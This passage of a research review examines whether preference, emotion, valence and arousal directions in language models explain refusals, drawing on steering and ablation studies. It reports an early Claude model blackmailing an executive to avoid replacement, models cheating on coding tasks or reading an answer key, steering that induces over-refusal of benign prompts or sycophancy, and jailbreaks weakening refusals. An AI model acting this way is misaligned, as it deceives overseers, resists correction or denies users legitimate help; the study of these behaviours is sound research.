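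The researchers suggest that the model uses many directions to compute its choices and can do without this one. They also suggest that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the activation to matter, but that fits poorly with the effect of removing random directions, which were just as small. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction overlaps a little with all of them, which may be why removing it did more damage. The researchers measured only choices in this experiment, so nobody knows whether ablating the preference vector would change how often Gemma refuses.

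To locate the choice itself, the researchers ran a final experiment in which they showed Gemma the same two tasks in both orders, copied the activation at the token that closes the user's turn from one run, and pasted it into the other. The model switched its choice in 57% of cases. Some of the information at that token is only a position, such as "the second task". In a smaller test, a pasted activation still changed the choice 31% of the time when the new prompt contained different tasks, compared with 84% when it contained the same ones. Information about the choice is therefore present in the short stretch of template tokens where refusals also formed in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Whether the model uses one mechanism for both is an open question.

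### From a score to a motive

If the preference score measures how much the model favours a task, combining the score with the model's behaviour might show why it behaved that way.

| Preference score | The model refuses | The model fulfils a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | safety motive | inappropriate compliance |
| **High** | another cause, such as missing information | changed persona |

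A low score with a refusal would mean that the model declined something it disfavours, presumably because of the harm. A low score with harmful fulfilment would mean that the model acted against its usual preferences, as when a disguised request gets past its refusals. A high score with harmful fulfilment would mean that the model was playing a character who finds the harm attractive. Strengthening refusal might be enough to deal with the second case, while the third could call for restoring the Assistant persona.

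Gilg and colleagues' measurements bear only on the right-hand column of the table. Gemma's score for harmful fulfilment was low under the Assistant and high under the evil persona, as the table predicts. But the replies were supplied, not written by Gemma. When a model answers a harmful request by itself, whatever in its activations led it to do so might also raise the score. A supplied reply doesn't come from those activations, so the low score under the Assistant might partly reflect that the Assistant would never have written it.

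Timing is also a problem, because a motive has to be present before the reply begins, and the score at the end of a reply can instead show how the model represents what it has apparently just done. The place to look for a motive is the end of the user's turn, where the evil persona did not reverse the sign in either model.

This matters for the evil persona. According to the post, harmful requests were by far its favourite kind of task. Yet in the steering experiments, Gemma under the same persona complied with none of the harmful requests until the researchers added the preference vector. In one printed reply, it rejected the role and called itself a harmless assistant. These refusals would go in the bottom row of the table if sorted by the persona's fitted utilities, but they would tend to go in the top row if sorted by the Assistant's preference vector, which, read at the user's turn,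 would still tend to score harmful requests below benign ones. The experiments used different prompts, and naming a harmful task as one's choice is easier than carrying it out. Even so, a model can evidently choose harmful tasks and still refuse them, which a single scale of preference can't represent.

There is even less evidence for the left-hand column. Steering shows that lowering the score can cause refusals, but not that ordinary refusals come with low scores, let alone that low scores cause them. No published study seems to have compared a model's own refusals with its own harmful answers along a preference vector.

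The closest evidence comes from a behavioural study. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) gave models a way to end the conversation and compared how often they used it with how often they refused. On most of the BailBench requests studied, models seldom left without also refusing. If leaving is a sign of aversion, then aversion and compliance rarely occurred together. Adding a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat refusals) and one reply to it earlier in the conversation made models leave substantially more often. This would be expected if the jailbreak weakened refusal more than aversion to the task, which is the pattern in the table's "inappropriate compliance" cell. But the models may have left because of the jailbreak itself rather than the request that followed.

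### Disliked tasks that are not harmful

Harm is probably not the main thing that lowers the score, so a low score and a refusal are probably not enough to infer a safety motive. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, then estimated how much each feature of a question raised or lowered its appeal. They report the results as Elo scores, the scale used to rank chess players. Converted into the chance that a question with the feature is chosen over an otherwise identical one, the results are roughly as follows.

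| Feature of the question | Elo | Chance that the model chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| High potential to help | +204 | 76% |
| High risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscenity | −463 | 7% |

The models avoided unwelcome truths and obscenity much more strongly than risk of harm. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had already filtered harmful questions out of the real ones, so even the riskiest questions were probably mild. In a separate experiment, many of the models also chose shorter versions of tedious tasks such as sorting lists alphabetically, and more capable models showed this tendency more strongly.

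The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) finds a similar mixture among whole conversations, which it scores on a scale where zero separates good experiences from bad ones. Assisting with fraud scored −1.13 and attempted jailbreaks −1.63, but writing low-quality text to attract search engines scored −1.17 and talking to a user in crisis −1.34. A probe trained on scores like these would give about the same reading for the fraud and the low-quality text. If the model refused both, we couldn't tell from the score alone that only the fraud refusal was about harm.

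For a model prompted with a mathematician persona, the three least-preferred tasks in Gilg and colleagues' rankings were a dialogue about global warming, a story about a dog and a cat, and a scene for a romantic comedy.

### Refusals that follow preference

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute provide the best evidence that preferences with no obvious connection to harm can affect refusals. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, they tested five leading models, which they do not name. They first had each model compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs, and computed a ranking from its choices. The models answered consistently, as this ranking had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with one that each model gave directly.

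In separate conversations, a user announced a lottery win of $1,000 and asked which of two recipients should get it. Models often refused to choose. The researchers repeated each question until they got a usable answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models needed more attempts when the question involved recipients they ranked lower, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When both recipients ranked low, refusals rose by more than the sum of the recipients' separate effects.

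These are correlations between ranks, with results pooled over thousands of questions. For a single question, the preferences explained only 5% to 31% of the variation in the number of attempts, depending on the model. So preference shifts the odds of a refusal, but whether a model refuses a given question depends mostly on other factors.

The reasons given for refusing also changed with the recipient's rank. In three of the models, 96–99% of refusals to choose between recipients called the choice a personal decision when the model ranked the recipient highly. For the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients, that share fell to 51–61%, and appeals to neutrality rose from 1–2% to 27–30%. Only the names in the user's question differed.

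In a second test, the user asked for help with a quiz question and promised to donate the prize. One model refused more often when the prize would go to a low-ranked recipient, another refused less often, a third showed no clear pattern, and two never refused. The first model was also more likely to object that helping would be cheating when the recipient was low-ranked. If cheating had been the real reason for its refusals, the recipient should have made no difference. A model can therefore cite ethical reasons for refusing when something else determined whether it refused, which is another reason to distrust the reasons models give.

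Slama and colleagues show that the frequency of refusals can follow a ranking that the user knows nothing about, in a task that most people would consider innocent. This doesn't establish that the models refuse what they dislike whether or not it is harmful, because the study measured preference by asking them which recipient had the most positive impact on the world. A low rank might mean that the model regards a recipient as useless or even damaging, and a refusal to recommend it could then be a cautious judgement about harm. The study is also correlational and includes no activation data.

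### Refusals that distort the utilities

Refusals also interfere with measuring preference. When the earlier post repeated its procedure on GPT-OSS-120B, the model refused about 35% of the harmful requests, 34% of those on security and law, and 26% of those about manipulating models. The probe did worse on these safety-related topics than on others. Oddly, it did better on them when they were left out of its training data than when they were included. The post's explanation is that refusals made the utilities for these topics unreliable, so training on them added noise.

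A task's estimated utility can depend on how the researcher treats refusals to choose. Suppose that a harmful task appears in 15 comparisons, always against tasks with a utility of 0. The model picks it twice, picks the other task eight times, and refuses to choose five times. If the researcher drops the refusals, the task wins 2 of 10 comparisons and its utility is about −0.84. If the researcher counts them as losses, it wins 2 of 15 and its utility is about −1.11. Neither number is clearly right, because a refusal to choose might mean that the model objects to the harmful task, to both tasks or to the question.

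A more extreme case comes from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which had models choose between a sure reward and a gamble. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of these choices that the researchers left it out of their analysis. It refused one task about autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure reward came first, although the order changes neither the harm nor the rewards. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused nothing. The refusals came from a safety filter that returns a code without a reason, so they may not be evidence of what the model prefers. This is also a problem for welfare research, because *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* lists more frequent refusals of benign prompts among the possible signs that a model is doing badly.

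Even with no missing data, the utilities of harmful requests are not independent of refusal. A harmful task may lose nearly every comparison because the model has learned to refuse it. The fitted utility then reflects this tendency to refuse, which the probe learns to predict. In that case, explaining a refusal by the task's low preference score would be nearly circular.

A direct test of the inference would compare harmful requests that a model itself refused with ones it answered, matched for wording, using a preference score from just before each reply. It would also need a separate harm reading for each request, to distinguish a low score for a harmful task from a low score for a dull one. Finally, it would need to measure utilities again under the persona the model was playing, with opting out as one of the choices. If the scores of the answered requests stayed low, the model would be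 complying with something it still disfavours. If they rose to the level of benign requests and the persona's choices had shifted with them, that would be good evidence of a changed persona.

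## Emotion, valence and reward directions that also move refusal

The utilities behind a preference vector partly reflect the model's training to refuse, so using them to explain refusals is nearly circular. Researchers can partly avoid this by defining good and bad from material that contains no refusals, such as stories about emotions or rewards in a game, and then testing whether the resulting direction affects refusal. Valence is the psychological term for how pleasant a state is, and arousal for how intense it is. Several teams have found directions for one or both in language models. These teams make claims about what the directions do and take no position on whether models feel anything.

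### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is

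v_e = (mean activation over stories about e) − (mean over all the emotions)

They then removed from each vector the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Increasing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, with the rest of the message unchanged, raised the "terrified" reading in later layers.

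To compare the vectors with preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked Claude which of two it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the answers into Elo scores. On the usual Elo scale, the difference between two scores R gives the chance that one option beats the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

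Separately, they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the activation of emotion vectors on the words that named it. Activation of the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's Elo score, and the "hostile" vector −0.74. Adding the "blissful" vector to those words raised an activity's score by 212 on average, so it would win about 77% of the time against an activity it had previously matched evenly. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303 on average, which would reduce that win rate to about 15%. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed each vector's original correlation with the score (r = 0.85).

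The vectors therefore influence which activities Claude says it prefers, but the choices were hypothetical. The added vectors were also half as long as a typical activation, whereas the preference vector in Gemma needed only about 6% of a typical activation's length. The "hostile" correlation could also arise because defrauding old people is a hostile act, whatever the model's attitude to it. The steering results are harder to explain that way, although adding the "hostile" vector to an activity might change what the activity seems to involve.

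The emotion vectors don't fully avoid the circularity either. The base model's preferences were similar to Claude's, except that Claude ranked misaligned and unsafe activities lower. So the part of the ranking most relevant to refusal comes partly from the later training, which also teaches models to refuse.

### Anger during a refusal

Sofroniew and colleagues also applied the vectors to transcripts from more than 6,000 evaluation scenarios. In one, a user asks for features that will keep young, lower-income players engaged with a game of chance. The "anger" vector was active while Claude, in its written reasoning, identified the request as concerning and listed how it would exploit vulnerable people. The vector was somewhat less active during the refusal, and much less when Claude asked whether it could help with something else. In transcripts from Claude's training, the "angry" vector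 was active on refusals of harmful content, including a request for features designed to addict children.

The gambling example fits the usual order, in which the model recognizes harm before it refuses. But the researchers found such cases by examining the transcripts where each vector was most active, so the examples can't show how often refusals come with anger.

The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at hand, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state for the Assistant in the activations. Readings at the last token before a reply predict the reply's emotional tone (r = 0.87) much better than readings at the end of the user's message do (r = 0.59). An anger reading just before a refusal may therefore reflect the refusal's tone rather than the reason for it.

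Their main steering experiments concerned other kinds of misconduct. In one scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 22% of runs without steering, 72% with the "desperate" vector and none with the "calm" vector. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so valence alone doesn't determine the outcome. On coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, the "desperate" vector increased cheating without leaving any clear sign of emotion in the text.

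### Rewards in a neutral maze

Stories about emotions bring harm in with them, since hostile characters hurt people. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tried to obtain a good–bad direction without such associations. They trained language models by reinforcement learning in a maze of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning, such as a ruler and a card index, where some emoji earned a reward and others a penalty. They then compared activations for moves that led to rewarded, punished and ordinary squares. If G, M and P are the three means, the vectors are

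reward = G − (M + P)/2

punishment = M − (G + P)/2

After training, the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. Part of this opposition comes from the formulas, because three equally distant means would already give a cosine of −0.5. Africa's *functional-wellbeing*, a replication in progress, reports an average cosine over late layers of −0.54 for Qwen3-4B, barely beyond −0.5, and −0.86 for Qwen3-14B. A Llama-3.1-8B run that did not master the maze gave +0.09. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a closer replication, reports a cosine of −0.57 before training and −0.95 after it, at the layer with the strongest opposition. The vectors also stay opposed when each is computed by subtracting P alone, where equally distant means would give +0.5. The formulas therefore don't seem to explain most of the opposition in well-trained models.

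Steering with the punishment vector made models refuse more, become less certain, make negative reports about themselves and backtrack excessively. The reward vector had the opposite effects. In a survey of this work, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (*Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, 2026) note that the refused prompts were benign. The punishment vector therefore produces over-refusal, even though nothing in the maze concerns harm.

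The effects persisted when the rewarded and punished emoji were swapped, and largely persisted when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning. The vectors also worked on models that had never been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training uses an axis that already exists, which they call functional welfare, meaning an estimate of how well things are going for the model relative to its goals. They don't claim that the model experiences welfare.

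The steered models may be declining because they represent themselves as likely to fail. The punishment vector raises the probability of words for failure and impossibility, which fits refusals based on inability better than refusals based on safety. Sorting the refusals by stated reason, as Joad and colleagues did for other directions, would help test this explanation.

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar direction in Qwen3-8B more modestly, as tracking whether the model's current strategy is likely to achieve its goals. The direction separates confident from unconfident answers, correct from corrupted code, and reasoning without backtracking from reasoning with it. Steering towards high value suppresses self-correction. On this description, a model that refuses under punishment steering would be closer to giving up than to objecting.

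### Arousal, refusal and agreement

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated valence from arousal in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. They used about 211,000 texts labelled as neutral or with any of 27 emotions, and computed a vector for each emotion by subtracting the mean activation on neutral texts. They also asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, then fitted two perpendicular axes so that each emotion's position along them matched its ratings.

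Lowering arousal in Llama increased refusals. At the strongest setting, refusals rose from 8% to 86% on XSTest and from 20% to 86% on OKTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Raising arousal by the same amount cut refusals of harmful HarmBench requests from 87% to 5%. Random directions had almost no effect.

These extremes exaggerate how much arousal controls refusal, because between 29% and 71% of the replies at that strength were abnormal text. At less than a quarter of the strength, where abnormal text was rare, HarmBench refusals moved by only about four points in either direction. The results from Qwen3-14B are better evidence, because it refused 67% of HarmBench requests at high arousal and 95.5% at low arousal, with under 1% abnormal text. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether the replies contained usable harmful content.

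Valence had a less consistent effect. Making it more negative raised XSTest refusals from 8% to 55%, and making it more positive lowered them to 2%, but the pattern was weaker on the other benchmarks.

The arousal axis has the more reliable effect on refusal, but it is less certain what that axis represents. Sun and colleagues compared positions along each axis with human ratings of 44,728 English words. The correlation reached 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, though arousal is hard to judge from isolated words. They also steered open-ended writing and had a separate model rate its arousal on a five-point scale. The strongest push towards low arousal lowered the rating by 0.16, while the opposite push raised it by 0.50. Steering towards low arousal can produce many more refusals while barely making the text calmer, which suggests that something other than calmness causes the refusals.

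Results from Claude raise further doubts about a general rule. Higher arousal made Llama more sycophantic as well as less likely to refuse. On political questions, its agreement with the user's stated opinion rose from 78% to 84% at high arousal and fell to 61% at low arousal. In Claude, adding the "calm" vector made replies more sycophantic, as did adding "happy" or "loving". Calm is a low-arousal emotion, so its effect is the opposite of what the Llama result would predict, perhaps because the Claude test used free-form replies to dubious claims instead of multiple-choice opinion questions.

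Anger doesn't fit the Llama results any better. It is a high-arousal emotion and was active as Claude considered requests that it went on to refuse, yet raising arousal made Llama refuse less. Both findings could hold if anger accompanies the recognition of harm and fades as the refusal begins, as it did in the gambling example. The effect of training Claude's base model into an assistant is consistent with the Llama results. This training moved activations away from exuberant and spiteful emotions and towards gloomy, reflective, low-arousal ones, and Llama refuses more at low arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the shift to training against both flattery and hostility, and do not link it to refusal.

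### An explanation from the words themselves

Emotion directions might affect refusal without changing how the model evaluates anything. A model's output stage scores each possible next token by comparing the final activation h with a vector u for that token. Leaving aside some rescaling, the score is h·u, so adding α times an axis a changes it to

(h + αa)·u = h·u + α(a·u)

The second term depends on the token, not the request. If words such as "can't" and "sorry" lie towards the low-arousal end of the axis, steering in that direction will make them more likely after any request, harmful or not.

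Sun and colleagues propose this explanation and call it lexical mediation. They found that words typical of refusals lie in the unpleasant, low-arousal region, and that words typical of compliance are more pleasant and about neutral in arousal. The words themselves are highly repetitive, with "I can't" in 77% of Llama's refusals and none of its compliant replies. On HarmBench, the probability that the reply begins with a typical refusal word closely follows the refusal rate:

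| Arousal steering | Probability of a refusal word first | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| None | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

Lexical mediation predicts this match, but a model refusing for some other reason would also give refusal words a high probability. Sun and colleagues therefore recorded the scores of 21 typical words at the start of the reply and held them at those values for every later token. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing the scores of 21 random words changed nothing. They conclude that refusal depends on these words and that steering works through them.

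The test doesn't establish that much. The typical words have high scores at the start of a reply, so freezing them keeps their scores high at every later position, where they may disrupt the sentence. Random words start with low scores, so freezing them would rarely do this. Freezing also didn't remove the effect of steering. With the words frozen, refusals fell to 26% without steering and 44% with mild steering towards low arousal. Steering therefore added 18 points, compared with 3.5 when the words were not frozen. The frozen scores already included the effect of steering on the first token, which may explain the difference.

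The positions of the words also pose a difficulty for a purely word-based account. By the averages that Sun and colleagues report, refusal and compliance words differ by 0.023 in valence but only 0.007 in arousal, so valence should be the better control, yet arousal was more reliable. (They also report an angle between the two groups that would make the difference mostly one of arousal, which doesn't agree with the averages.) They do not claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism, and the evidence supports it as a contributing cause.

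The same explanation could apply in part to the maze results, since the punishment vector promotes words of failure and impossibility. One way to check is Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, in which "Certainly" means that a request could cause harm. Low arousal or punishment steering should turn a "No" about a harmless request into "Certainly" if it makes the request itself seem worse, but not if it only promotes words of refusal.

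### A direction that can steer but is barely used

Even if a direction affects more than word choice, the model may not rely on it in ordinary use. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in a study of what a valence direction represents. Their models moved through a text maze in which a gust of wind always carried them onto a square worth either 15 or −15 points. In half of the runs, a message three steps earlier announced where the wind would take them. The models could not avoid the wind, so the announcement gave them information without affecting the outcome. The valence direction is the mean activation after good outcomes minus the mean after bad ones.

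If the direction represents how good the outcome was, its reading should not depend on how the environment reports the score. To check, they fitted the direction in one condition and measured its AUROC in another. The share of its accuracy that survives is

retained = (AUROC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUROC in the original condition − 0.5)

In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted on scores given as numbers had an AUROC of 0.670 on numbers and 0.648 on sentences, so it retained 0.87 of its margin above chance (0.148/0.170). The direction evidently doesn't depend on a particular format. A direction fitted on announced outcomes transferred much less well to unannounced ones, even though the model received the same explicit score in both cases. Its AUROC fell from 0.830 to 0.580, retaining only 0.24 of the margin.

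| Model | Retained in a new format | Retained without an announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.61 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B after maze training | 0.97 | 0.40 |

Gemma's value is above 1 because its direction worked better on sentences than on the numbers it was fitted on. When the score came as a sentence in both histories, Gemma and GPT-OSS retained about 0.7. The size of the loss therefore varies, but every model's reading depended on history.

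Editing the transcripts showed that the reading depended more on what the model had been told to expect than on the report of what had happened. The comparison used readings from one turn after the wind, in runs where the landing message gave only the new position. Swapping good and bad announcements slightly more than cancelled the difference in the reading between good and bad outcomes, while swapping the landing messages removed only 18% of it.

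Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether the direction guides behaviour by adding it and then removing it. Adding it at the strength a bad announcement normally produces changed 3.8% of Qwen3-4B's moves, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1%. The direction can therefore steer the model, but an actual bad announcement changed about 41% of moves. Removing the direction left almost all of the model's ordinary response to the announcements intact. The difference between its moves after good and bad announcements fell from 0.313 to 0.303, compared with 0.314 after removing a random direction.

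A steering experiment alone would have suggested that this direction carries the model's response to good and bad news. The preference vector in Gemma shows a similar combination, unlike the direction behind safety refusals.

Training can increase a model's reliance on the direction. After Qwen3-4B had learned the maze, removing the direction at three layers shrank the response to the announcement by 19%, compared with 2% before training. The direction also predicted the reward still to come much better. But its reading still depended on the announcement, so even after training it did not simply measure the outcome.

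The removals covered only the token at which the model chose its move, in one or three layers, so later layers could have recovered the information from earlier tokens. A broader removal might show more dependence. The direction also isn't identical to Han and colleagues' reward vectors, and the comparison before and after training uses a single run.

### What a low reading would mean for a refusal

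If valence readings depend on history, a low reading when a model refuses a harmless request may predate the request, so it doesn't necessarily show that the model regards the request as bad. Jhaveri and colleagues found that merely rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers raised several indicators of frustration and made the model more likely to break rules, increasing how often it read an answer key by 38 percentage points. If such a model then refused a request, a low reading might reflect the earlier rejections.

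Harmful requests have the same problem. If one user states a harmful purpose at the start of a conversation and another reveals it only in the final message, a direction like the one in the maze could give different readings for the two, even though both users asked for the same thing. A researcher comparing the motives behind refusals would need to match requests on conversation history as well as harm and wording.

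The direction could still be related to valence even though it depends on history. People's disappointment also depends on what they expected, and Li, Chen and colleagues point out that their results are compatible with a state that partly depends on expectation. The results do count against treating the reading as a measure of the outcome alone, and a motive depends on how the particular request is evaluated.

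States produced by steering can also affect behaviour differently from those that arise without it. Jhaveri and colleagues describe work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg on a "pain direction", which responds to harm aimed at the model. Steering along it raised the rate of choices that harmed the user from 0–4% to 25–75%. But when the context raised the reading without steering, the model never chose the harmful option. If refusal behaves similarly, we can infer little from a large steering effect about whether ordinary refusals begin with a low valence reading.

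Jhaveri and colleagues propose three tests to apply before attributing such a state to a model. Several measures of the state should agree, the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and a model trained to change the state should still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation. The last test holds the conversation history fixed, which answers part of the objection from the maze. But none of the tests requires removing the direction used to measure the state, so a state could pass all three even if that direction did not contribute to the refusal.
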